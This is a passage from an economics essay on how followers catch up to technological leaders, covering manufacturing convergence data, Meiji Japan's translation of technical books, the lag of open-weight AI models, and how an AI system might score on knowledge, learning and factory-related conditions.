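where L₀ is productivity in the previous period. If β is negative, countries that start lower grow faster. A follower whose share of frontier productivity is a will have a share of a raised to the power (1 + β)ⁿ after n years. Rodrik's main estimate, for 118 countries, was a convergence rate of 2.9 per cent a year.

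Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) reassessed the evidence in a paper with the same main title, *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, and found no such convergence. Their newer data cover 68 countries from 1990 to 2018 and include self-employed and informal workers. They also adjusted for price differences sector by sector. The table applies both sets of estimates to a country that starts at a tenth of the frontier.

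| Estimate | β per year | Share of frontier after 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, Rodrik | −0.029 | 36% |
| Manufacturing, Herrendorf and colleagues | −0.0015 (not distinguishable from zero) | 11% |
| Agriculture, Herrendorf and colleagues | −0.0036 | 12% |
| Market services, Herrendorf and colleagues | −0.0059 | 14% |
| Whole economy, Herrendorf and colleagues | −0.0076 | 16% |

The contrast remains when the comparison is limited to the same 48 countries from 1995 to 2005. The older data show convergence of 1.8 per cent a year, while the newer data show divergence of 1 per cent. Rodrik converted output into dollars at market exchange rates because he had no better price data. This biases the results slightly towards convergence, but the newer data still show divergence when converted the same way.

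Herrendorf and colleagues attribute much of the difference to workers missing from the older figures, which come from surveys that leave out small or unregistered firms. In more than 40 per cent of the 30 countries they checked, the surveys captured less than half of manufacturing employment on average. Registered firms probably also leave out their informal workers when they answer surveys. A factory with 100 workers and output of $1 million produces $10,000 per worker, but if it reports only 80 workers, its productivity appears to be $12,500. Countries where coverage fell tended to show faster productivity growth, and without the countries where it fell most, the convergence was no longer statistically significant. That last check is only suggestive, because a smaller sample makes any result less certain.

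Rodrik claimed convergence only for organised, formal manufacturing, so large modern factories may have caught up while small workshops did not. Herrendorf and colleagues doubt that the older data can show even this, because some workers went unreported. Their own result is an average for the whole sector, so we can infer little from it about particular plants. It counts against the idea that a large gap is enough for catch-up. In the logistic rule, Cohen and Levinthal's theory and Lall's account, catch-up also depends on something that poor countries often lack, but the absence of convergence on average doesn't show which of the three identifies the right condition.

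American states, which share a currency, a language and a federal government, have converged much faster. Klein, Leon-Ledesma and Crafts (2025), in *A Long-Run Perspective on Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, followed more than 120 industries across 48 states from 1880 to 2007 and found a rate of 7.6 per cent a year. That rate closes half the gap in about nine years, compared with 24 at Rodrik's rate. Common institutions may be the reason, but workers and capital also move easily between states, and no state was as far behind as the poorest countries.

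The evidence on whether some industries are easier to catch up in is mixed. Carree, Klomp and Thurik (1999), in *Productivity Convergence in OECD Manufacturing Industries*, found that catch-up differed widely between industries in 18 rich countries. The differences were correlated with average labour productivity, which they used as a rough measure of how much knowledge and capital an industry requires. Bekkers, Landesmann and Macskasi tested the role of tacit knowledge more directly. From 1960 to 2000, industries that relied more on tacit knowledge caught up more slowly. In other data for 1997 to 2011, this was true only of services, while manufacturing industries that relied more on tacit knowledge caught up faster. An earlier version of the work, *Trade in services versus trade in manufactures*, measured tacit knowledge by the share of complex tasks in an industry's work. This is a rough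 proxy, since complex tasks can be well documented.

Industries that use little advanced technology sometimes converge more slowly than those that use a lot. Erten and Schwank (2021), in *Rethinking Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing in the Age of New Technologies*, found this pattern in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. One possible reason is that a poor country's few high-technology plants often belong to foreign firms that bring their own experts.

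### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that a person who could read only Arabic in 1870 had 71 to choose from. English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84 per cent of all technical books. Their paper, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, examines whether a lack of written knowledge had kept other countries from using the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. Japan offers a test because its government removed that obstacle in about two decades during the Meiji period (1868–1912).

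Translators first needed a shared technical vocabulary. Japanese had no word for the telegraph, and a translated book was of little use if each translator invented a different word. A government institute, founded after American warships arrived in 1853, produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger dictionary appeared in 1871. Translators formed new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so the telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". Of the people known to have translated technical books between 1870 and 1885, 74 per cent had worked for the government. The national library's count of technical books in Japanese rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

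Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 until 1884, when their share started to rise. From 1896 it averaged more than twice the earlier level for over forty years.

To check that this was more than a coincidence, Juhász and colleagues compared industries. The Industrial Revolution had transformed cotton spinning and barely touched lead mining, so spinners had more to gain from technical books. The three economists collected 460 technical manuals in English, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their vocabulary with that of summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere, and calculated for each industry i

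BPR_i = (P · M_i) / (‖P‖ ‖M_i‖)

Here P is the list for the patents and M_i is the list for the industry's manuals. British Patent Relevance (BPR) is 0 if the two lists share no words and 1 if the words appear in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146 and lead 0.007. Using English manuals avoided the bias that could have arisen if Japanese translators favoured industries that already looked promising.

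Between the early 1880s and the years just before 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries with a score one standard deviation higher. Productivity, which Juhász and colleagues inferred from trade flows, grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster. Between 1875 and 1880, before most of the books existed, high-scoring industries had slower export growth. There was no clear relationship over the period from 1875 to 1890, but there was a strong positive one from 1875 to 1895. By 1895 Japan had been open to trade for 37 years and the Meiji government had been in power for 27, so neither the opening to trade nor the change of government explains the timing well.

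The comparison with other countries is less clear-cut. In regions that did not use one of the four main technical languages, export growth was 7 points a year lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. In regions other than Japan that did use one, it was about 0.8 points higher, close to zero. Technical books may have protected those regions from decline in these industries, but only Japan had a large gain. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan, as a late industrialiser, had more to learn. If so, the effect depended on how far behind a country was as well as on its access to technical books.

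Schooling is the most serious rival explanation. Between 1879 and 1890, elementary enrolment rose from 58 to 91 per cent among boys and from 23 to 72 per cent among girls, just as the number of technical books was growing fastest. The two probably worked together, since people had to be able to read to use the books, and their effects cannot be separated using the Japanese figures. The score also accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth between Japanese industries.

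The government did not think books were enough, so it hired 2,400 foreigners, who gave Japan 9,506 person-years of training. One purchasing agent said Japan should ship back a "live machine", meaning an instructor, with each dead one. Engineering students did long internships in mines and other companies. The economist Serguey Braguinsky found that 1890s cotton mills with a college-educated engineer had higher total factor productivity and better returns, though good mills may also have attracted engineers more easily.

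By 1910 Japan's mills got nearly as much output from each machine as British mills did, but their labour productivity was still lower because they used far more workers per machine.

Communist China also codified technical knowledge, but with much less success. Its stock of technical books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per head in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies and conclude that codification is necessary but not sufficient. Their claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. It is harder to show from one country's success that codification is necessary, although the pattern across industries makes this more believable.

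Japan in 1870 belongs in the second row of forecasts because it had a large gap and weak expertise in modern industry. It gained little from the gap in the first 15 years of the Meiji period, which counts against any theory that a large gap is enough for rapid catch-up. Growth came after the state had supplied some of the missing knowledge. Gerschenkron's theory explains why the state took on this role, and Cohen and Levinthal's explains why Japan needed knowledge in particular.

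### Open-weight AI models

The lag between closed and open-weight AI models is much shorter. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

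The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) lists later results showing a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for questions about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong comparing public and private tests, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Nearly every theory would predict a short lag here. The developers of leading open-weight models already build large models themselves, so they have prior related knowledge and production experience. They also do their own research, which Cohen and Levinthal would expect to help them understand other people's. Many methods are available in papers and code, and a follower can study a finished model by asking it questions. Because closed models improve quickly, a gap of 8 points is a lag of only a few months.

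The theories make the same forecast for a follower like this one, with a small gap and strong expertise, so this case doesn't help us choose between them. A newcomer with money and the published papers but no experienced staff would be a better test. The measure also compares models, not companies. If a company publishes the weights of one model and keeps a better one private, the lag partly reflects its choice of what to release. Epoch AI also uses the best open-weight models at each date, so the figure measures the lag of the most successful followers, not a typical one.

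### Other things that could have set the speed

Selection of this kind affects the historical evidence too. Japan attracts researchers because it succeeded. Average productivity in an industry can also rise when its weakest firms close, even if nobody has learned anything. If five plants produce 20 units per worker and five equally large ones produce 40, the average is 30. It rises to 40 when the first five shut.

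Rising demand can also look like learning. Japanese exports might have grown because foreigners wanted more cotton yarn. Juhász and colleagues estimated productivity in a way that separates the strength of the exporting industry from demand in each importing country, and they still found an effect. The number of telephones in a country doesn't alone allow a similar separation.

Most of the convergence studies measure labour productivity, which rises when workers get more machines, even if they don't use them any better. A country that saves heavily or borrows cheaply can therefore seem to learn fast. Capital also pays for learning. By 1884 Japan collected eight times as much tax per head as China, largely because of an 1873 land tax, so it could afford schools, translators and foreign engineers.

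War can abruptly change the speed of catch-up. The rate of convergence between American states rose from 5.5 per cent a year in 1930–40 to 10.6 per cent in 1940–47, when military orders reshaped industry. Japan went to war with China in 1894, close to when the effect of technical knowledge appears. The result holds when Juhász and colleagues leave out exports to Asia, so a wartime change in Asian markets is unlikely to explain it. But the military threat from the West had led the government to start translating.

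Trade policy is harder to rule out as an explanation. Japan opened to trade decades too early to explain the turning point, but governments elsewhere raised and lowered barriers throughout the period. Juhász and Steinwender find in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* that nineteenth-century states used a vast range of policies to promote industry, and that there is still little research on the economic effects of those policies.

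### A scorecard for followers

Seven conditions recur across the theories. Researchers have measured how some of them affect the speed of catch-up and how others affect related outcomes, such as the chance of entering an industry.

| Condition | What favours fast catch-up | Measured effect on speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A large backlog that the follower is able to use | Yes, but conditional: rich countries' industries closed about 7% of it a year, while manufacturing in 68 countries did not converge |
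| Prior related knowledge | Staff who already know the field and can read about it | Partly: in Meiji Japan, productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster where British patents were more relevant |
| Effort | Research, training and trial runs | Yes for research: spending 5% of value added raised that 7% to 12% |
| Ease of learning | Written instructions, few specialists, slow change | Yes, but the sign differs between periods |
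| Production experience | Years of running and altering similar plants | No general rate: training raised output in Chinese steel plants |
| Related industry | Suppliers, repairers and skilled workers nearby | No: researchers have measured the odds of entry |
| Institutions | Finance, stable rules, competition, a capable state | Not separately: American states converge quickly, but they share much else |

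Comparisons of firms within countries also support the second and third lines. Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, find that the least productive firms tend to catch up with their country's best, and that the strength of this tendency varies between firms and sectors in a way that fits absorptive capacity. National schooling belongs partly on the second line, although the threshold of about 1.8 years poorly predicted which countries above it would catch up. The time an infant industry needs depends on all seven conditions, so it cannot be used to score any one of them.

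Anyone using the scorecard has to fill it in before the follower succeeds or fails, or it will only restate the result. Adding up the scores would also be a mistake, because a very low score on one line can cancel high scores on the others, as the lack of training did at Tangshan.

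## How an AI would score on knowledge and learning

Three of the seven conditions on the scorecard concern knowledge and learning: prior related knowledge, effort, and ease of learning. An AI system's score on them depends on what we count as the learner. The learner could be a model alone, meaning the trained software and whatever text a user gives it. It could be a model inside an established firm that has records, staff and machines. Or it could be a model directing a new enterprise that has money but no plant or staff yet.

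Suppose all three had to make battery cells. The model on its own can describe how to coat an electrode evenly. The established firm can check that description against ten years of its own coating records and ask the operator who ran the line for most of that time. The new enterprise has only the description, which competitors using the same model can also get, and it still has to hire its first operator.

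A model alone has no company in which to apply knowledge, so strictly speaking it can score only on what Zahra and George called potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge.

A model might use know-how in three ways. It can recite it, for example by explaining why too much carbon makes steel brittle. It can guide a person, by telling a furnace hand when to take a sample and how to respond to the result. Or it can perform the task, by controlling the oxygen supply itself. A written exam tests only reciting. Guiding also depends on whether the person asks the right questions and can carry out the answers, and performing depends on instruments and machines.

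### Breadth, copies and cheap effort

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, which developers train to predict the next word in huge collections of text. The text covers fields such as metallurgy, accounting and patent law, a far wider range than any engineer could read. Cohen and Levinthal cited Herbert Simon's view that innovation comes from having different kinds of knowledge in the same mind. If he was right, this breadth should be an advantage.

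But Cohen and Levinthal also warned that "breadth of knowledge cannot be superficial to be effective". They cite a 1985 study by Peter Pirolli and John Anderson, which found that almost all students learning to program wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. A model could also imitate examples without being able to handle a new case, so a fair test of depth has to use problems unlike those in its training.

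Models do well on many written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use several leading models outperformed novices without them on seven of eight sets of digital biology tasks. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, and the models alone often did better still. So lack of depth is not the obvious weakness in work done entirely on a screen. But depth varies between tasks, and users can't always tell when a task is beyond a model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 for a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct solution.

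A firm can also run many copies of a model at once. Because the copies have the same training, they have the common language that Cohen and Levinthal thought colleagues need, but they also tend to miss the same things. Suppose ten engineers with different backgrounds each have a 30 per cent chance of seeing why a batch failed. If those chances are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. If ten copies of a model either all find the cause or all miss it, the chance is still 30 per cent. Copies that get different documents or instructions will give different answers, so their chance of finding the cause probably lies in between.

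A model could probably meet part of the effort condition easily, because it can go through manuals, fault reports and patents day and night at low cost. But the effort that Cohen and Levinthal had in mind also included practice on many related problems, which in manufacturing means trial runs. Suppose a trial takes 20 hours on the production line and 4 hours to analyse before the next one can start. If a model does the analysis instantly, the plant can run 20 per cent more trials. A thousand copies of the model could not increase that number, although they might choose better trials, so that the plant needs fewer.

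A general-purpose model starts with no firm-specific knowledge. If the firm has extensive written records, the model can process in an afternoon what would take a new engineer months to read, but this doesn't help with knowledge that nobody wrote down.

One of those things is often who knows what. Cohen and Levinthal considered it critical to know who can help with a problem and who could use a new piece of information. A staff directory lists job titles, but not that a fitter who retired last year was the only person who could stop pump four from shaking.

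### Data as part of a firm's knowledge

Mattia Pedota, a management researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, thinks the theory of absorptive capacity needs revising because it assumes that only people learn. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, mapped the existing research on AI and how firms handle knowledge, then conducted 40 interviews with managers and technical staff at eight Italian "AI-first" firms, which treat AI as a core asset. All eight had fewer than 250 employees, used AI themselves and sold it to other companies. Some specialised in medical diagnostics, credit scoring or generating content, while others served any industry.

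One of Pedota's four additions to the theory is to count a firm's data, which he calls its data heritage, as part of its knowledge base. In the original theory, data on software bugs would belong to a firm's knowledge of software. Pedota argues that the data also matters as a whole, because a model trained on all of it can find patterns across departments and fields.

He then separates the effort to absorb data from the effort to absorb knowledge. Collecting, cleaning and combining large amounts of data requires specialised staff and uses money that could otherwise fund research. The head of analytics at one firm described choosing new samples so that a few measurements would give as much information as possible, a method the firm had used on a Formula One project. In the battery example, this could save more time than faster analysis. Instant analysis shortens each round of trials by a sixth,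 but halving the number of trials the plant needs by choosing them better would halve the total time.

Pedota's third addition is what he calls the virtualisation of tacit knowledge. When a firm trains a model on records of skilled practice, the model stores some of the skill as numbers. The firm can then use it in other departments at little extra cost, even after the skilled person has left. He recognises that this is mainly a way of using knowledge rather than teaching it, but thinks employees may learn some of the skill if they work with the model long enough and can see which factors drive its recommendations.

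The last addition, cognitive duality, is a firm's ability to use human and machine learning together. The firm needs people who understand its field and people who understand AI, and the two groups have to talk often. The AI specialists need to hear when conditions in the plant change, and the plant's engineers need to know enough about the model to judge whether it still fits those conditions.

### Does AI need knowledge of the same field?

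Pedota's boldest claim is that AI's ability to derive knowledge from data depends only on the algorithms and the volume, variety and quality of the data, not on previous knowledge in the same domain. If he is right, lockout is much less of a threat. A firm that had left silicon manufacturing could return by buying data and a good model, without having followed each generation of the technology.

His own findings make this claim hard to accept for a whole firm. He says experts in the field have to identify the relevant data, recognise anomalies and notice when a model no longer fits the conditions. The head of innovation at one of the firms he studied said that in ten years he had never seen anyone with deep-learning skills who also had the insight into a specific business problem that disruptive innovation requires. The claim may still hold for a narrower step, in which an algorithm finds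 a pattern in data that somebody has already selected.

Even that step depends on the field more than Pedota's wording suggests, because data about a field are a form of prior related knowledge. Ten years of credit records contain nothing about why an electrode coating cracks. General training helps with new subjects, since a model that has already learned language from ordinary text needs fewer examples of a particular job, but it still needs some. AI seems to let a firm hold more of its prior knowledge in records and less in people's heads, so it helps little if the firm has neither records nor knowledgeable staff.

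The interviews are a good source of ideas about how firms use AI, but they are weak evidence for those ideas because the people interviewed worked for companies that sell AI. Pedota also did not measure how quickly any firm learned or compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. For future studies, he suggests measures such as the number of data sources, the proportion of data scientists and the stock of AI patents. Like R&D budgets, these could mislead because they count what a firm has rather than what it can do with it.

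### Learning from the best customer-support workers

The best evidence that a model can pass on tacit knowledge comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people, most of them working in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Good support workers know when to ask another question before suggesting a fix and how to calm a frustrated customer, skills that are hard to put into rules.

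The company's AI supplier trained GPT-3, an early large language model, further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, rather than trying to write such rules. The training gave more weight to chats by top performers. The assistant then monitored each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30 per cent more. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as workers without it who had more than six. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so access was not randomised, but a randomised pilot with about 50 workers had similar results.

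Some of the gain may have come from codified knowledge, since the assistant also provided links to technical documents. But the language of weaker workers became more like that of stronger ones, which suggests they were picking up habits as well as facts. When software failures cut off the assistant, workers were still more productive than they had been before they had it. The effect was greatest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely, although they may simply have been keener to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* treats the finding as an exception, because most research on AI and productivity measures what people produce while they have the tool.

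A more recent experiment suggests that such assistants may improve how workers deal with customers more than how well they solve problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave support workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba access to an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the number who returned with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

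Weaker workers at Alibaba also benefited most from the AI assistant. Among the top fifth of workers, customer ratings fell and more customers contacted support again. Overreliance is an unlikely cause, because these workers used the assistant less than others did. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once.

Experts often can't explain their own skill, so records of their work may teach more than their advice. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using conversations between tutors and children who had made mistakes in mathematics. They had GPT-4o work out the steps behind expert tutors' replies, and compared its guidance with a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with experts. About 450 people who had never tutored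 mathematics then replied to children's mistakes, using one kind of guidance or none. Those who used GPT-4o's guidance scored closer to the experts than those who used the three-step method.

GPT-4o scored each reply on how useful, caring and human it sounded, and Cho and colleagues also had experienced tutors rate a sample. Their analysis suggests that the model mainly captured how experts communicate. No child read the replies, so the study can't show whether the guidance would help anyone learn mathematics.

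A written record of tutoring or customer support contains nearly everything that the expert and the other person said. A steelworks log may record that a furnace hand reduced the air blast at ten past three, but not the colour of the metal that made him do it. For a model to learn the connection, the firm would have to record what he saw as well as what he did.

### Novices in a laboratory

Guiding people through physical work has proved harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the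 time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed. They estimate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

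They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 people in 100 would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would with models as well, with a range from about 7 to 26. The model group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps recorded, a higher proportion of the model group than of the internet-only group completed the step.

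The results do not show models simply helping with codified knowledge and failing with tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But 55 per cent of the internet group and 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for this task. They did worse at helping people assemble DNA, where they often made errors in codified knowledge by producing incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials.

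Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what a healthy culture looks like, which is hard to describe in words. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, so it is not clear that using them more would have helped.

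Prior related knowledge still matters when a person takes advice from a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. That could help explain why gains are much larger on digital tasks than in laboratory work, though laboratory work also requires manual skill. The customer-support assistant avoided part of the problem by monitoring the chat and offering suggestions without being asked.

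Camera-based systems may offer similar help with physical tasks. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) tested one that uses augmented reality to add digital instructions to what the user sees. In simulated operations, staff assembled surgical instruments faster with it than with a paper manual, and their average rating of mental demand on a standard questionnaire fell from 76 to 43. The benefit went mainly to people who had used the instruments fewer than four times in practice. The system was not a language model, and following instructions for a known set of instruments is much simpler than finding out why a production line makes bad cells.

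The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted similar help with hands-on work. They favoured voice control and diagrams on a screen, and generally preferred an assistant to stay in the background unless they were about to make a critical error.

### Learning after deployment

A plant keeps changing after a firm installs a model. The people who work there learn from the changes, but a language model usually does not, because its weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. It can still use notes and records supplied with each request. Pedota reports that firms have to monitor their models continuously and retrain them periodically as conditions change.

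Retraining a model on a firm's records can also preserve bad habits. Cohen and Levinthal mention what Barbara Levitt and James March called a competency trap. A firm gets good results from an inferior method, so it keeps using it and never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. If a battery plant replaces its coating process, a model trained on ten years of records from the old process may keep recommending settings that no longer work.

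The supply of new expertise may also shrink. In the customer-support study, top workers followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the model may be worse at solving new problems. A firm could reduce this risk by having some of its best people work without the assistant, which might also avoid the losses that Alibaba saw among its top performers.

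### Scores for a model, a firm and a new enterprise

The scores below are judgements made before any of these learners has succeeded or failed, as the scorecard requires. They assume a general-purpose language model and a manufacturing process that outsiders can read about but have never run.

| Condition | Model alone | Model in an established firm | Model directing a new enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
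| Prior related knowledge | High on published knowledge, none about a particular plant | High if the firm has good records and experts who can check the model's output | High on published knowledge, but no plant records and at first nobody to check the output |
| Effort | High for reading and analysis, none for trial runs | High, within the number of trials the plant can run | High for planning, low for practice until it has a plant |
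| Ease of learning | High for codified knowledge, low for skills nobody has recorded | Higher where the firm's records link actions to results | Same as for a model alone until its own work produces records |

The established firm scores highest, but only if its records are useful and its experts are willing to work with the model and able to find its mistakes. A model can learn little from ten years of machine settings if the company didn't record which cells later failed.

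A new enterprise could keep better records than an established firm because it can decide what to measure before it buys its first machine. Its new staff would have no old procedures to learn, which would shorten one of the delays Cohen and Levinthal expected when a firm hires experts. But the model's managers or advisers would have to choose those experts with no one in the company able to judge their work.

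How fast a latecomer catches up also depends on whether the leading firm gains just as much from AI. The customer-support study is encouraging on this point. If a weaker worker solves 1.5 problems an hour and a strong one solves 3, a 30 per cent gain for the weaker worker alone raises his output from 50 to 65 per cent of the strong worker's.

That happened inside one company, which owned the records of its best workers. A latecomer does not usually own the records of the firm it is trying to catch up with, and that firm has good reason to keep them private. At Tangshan, a model trained on the plant's own records would have had many bad batches to learn from and few good ones. It would have needed the records from Baotou, which the Chinese government could have provided because it owned both plants.

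## How an AI would score on factories, suppliers and institutions

An AI model can read every manual in a steelworks and still have no furnace, crew or ore supplier. The other four conditions on the scorecard (gap, production experience, related industry and institutions) depend mostly on things like these.

### A latecomer without a factory

An AI that enters manufacturing is a latecomer because people developed the industry first. It has a large backlog of human know-how to learn from, which Gerschenkron thought an advantage, and it has no old plant to protect. A company that lets a model direct its first factory can lay out the production line for robots from the start.

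The productivity gap is harder to score, because an AI model that makes no steel has no productivity to compare with the frontier's. A new company with one badly run plant does, but the catch-up equations give very different growth rates for it. If its productivity is 1 per cent of the frontier's, and the illustrative parameters are the same as before, the Nelson–Phelps rule gives growth of 198 per cent a year, the logistic rule 4 per cent and Verspagen's 0.5 per cent. A huge gap therefore helps an AI only if it can already use most of what it borrows.

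### Buying a factory with its crew

One way round this is to work through existing firms. The AI then takes over their scores, good and bad.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund to buy manufacturers and bring AI into them. According to Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026), the Journal cited investor documents and people familiar with the talks, and a spokesperson for Bezos did not immediately comment. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) connected the fund to Project Prometheus, an AI company that Bezos helps run.

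Prometheus itself builds tools for designing physical products. Bezos said in a May interview that it has "nothing to do with robotics", according to GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time* (2026). In June it announced $12 billion of new funding, but he and his co-founder, Vik Bajaj, would not discuss the holding company, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical*, citing the Financial Times, describes a company that would take stakes in industrial firms, which is not the same as buying them outright. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026) reported in *估值 410 亿美元，贝佐斯打造「物理世界的 OpenAI」* that by November Bezos was talking about investing in some of the traditional firms that use Prometheus's tools. The fund therefore illustrates this route but is not yet evidence that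 it works.

In Gerschenkron's terms, such a fund would be a substitute for prerequisites, like the German investment banks. It would also get crews who know their machines and suppliers who know what the plant needs, but it could easily lose some of that knowledge. Suppose AI saves a plant $2 million a year in engineering time, and the plant lets three experienced technicians go. If scrap then rises from 5 to 8 per cent of $100 million of output, the extra scrap costs $3 million and the plant is worse off.

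Existing firms are also poorly prepared. The Industrial Brain's *Two AIs*, a 2026 newsletter article, cites a survey in which 98 per cent of manufacturers were exploring AI automation but only 20 per cent felt fully prepared to use it at scale. Redwood Software, which produced the survey, sells automation software, so it had a reason to find both interest and unmet need.

### Records that the seller does not have

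Access to data is another reason to buy manufacturers. Developers could train language models on text from the web, but Bezos and Bajaj told Axios that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data". Firms also guard their data. Bezos advised companies with unique data not to share it, according to 宇航猿.

A factory's owner can get past secrecy but cannot obtain records that nobody made. 宇航猿 writes that experienced workers in precision casting still search X-ray images for cracks, add insulation to parts of the mould and try again. Many traditional plants lack even basic digital monitoring. The Industrial Brain explains that old controllers that do send data may send only a register number and a value, such as "40001: 500". Somebody has to know that register 40001 holds, say, the temperature of the third heating zone. The newsletter also cites estimates that up to 70 per cent of critical manufacturing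 knowledge is undocumented, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

A plant can run hundreds of experiments and still have little data to train a model on. Suppose a car factory introduces new colours every year, and the plastic bumpers always come out a slightly different shade from the metal doors. Engineers adjust the pigment and repaint test parts until the two match. The results stay in emails and spreadsheets, and next year's team, which has its own budget, starts again.

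A new owner could make the engineers record every trial in the same format, but would then have to wait for enough trials. If a useful model needs 300 trials, a plant that runs 30 a year would take ten years to supply them, while ten such plants could do it in one year. This may be the best argument for buying many manufacturers instead of one, but it holds only if their machines and materials are similar enough for the results to be comparable.

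Simulation can supply some of what is missing. Bajaj says Prometheus trains its models largely on data from its own physics simulations, which reduces its need for other firms' secrets. A simulation can calculate how a valve of a given shape heats up, but it can account for one particular milling machine drifting by two thousandths of an inch on hot days only if someone has measured the drift and entered it.

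### Building new industry from nothing

An AI-directed company could instead build its own plants, which would mean going through the stages of capability that Lall described. It might go through them in an odd order, designing a machine with a model's help before anyone in the company has serviced one.

Bezos's public claims are about design. According to HotNews.ro's *Jeff Bezos explică de ce AI-ul actual nu poate construi obiecte fizice*, he said Prometheus's tools can finish in 12 hours design work that would take 10 to 20 people six to nine months. The examples were analogue chips, radios and valves. This is a company's claim about its own product, and a finished design may still be difficult to manufacture. Bezos also said he could read 1,000 books about gymnastics and remain a terrible gymnast. Prometheus has leased 100,000 square feet in an Oakland industrial complex, and JawaPos'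 *Bezos Bawa Ambisi AI ke Dunia Fisik* (2026) reports that the site is expected to be for manufacturing, so the company may be trying to gain practical experience.

A new company can get some benefit from related industry by choosing a site near machinists and toolmakers, but it still has to persuade suppliers to serve an unknown customer. Demand for AI may also make some of its equipment scarce. The Industrial Brain reports that SK Hynix, a large memory maker, had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, and that chipmakers were moving capacity from factory controllers towards AI chips.

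Among institutions, finance looks the easiest to obtain, judging by Prometheus's $12 billion. Regulatory approvals could take longer. Under American draft guidance from January 2025, a drug maker that uses AI to support manufacturing or quality decisions would have to establish the model's credibility in seven steps. Retraining the model on new data requires documented change control, so a model that improves every week could create a lot of paperwork. Aviation regulators are starting with low-risk uses, such as predicting when parts will need maintenance.

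As with knowledge and learning, the scores below are judgements made in advance.

| Condition | Model alone | Model in an established firm | Model directing a new enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No score, because it produces nothing to compare | The firm's own gap, large or small | A large backlog to use and no old plant, but an unknown starting productivity |
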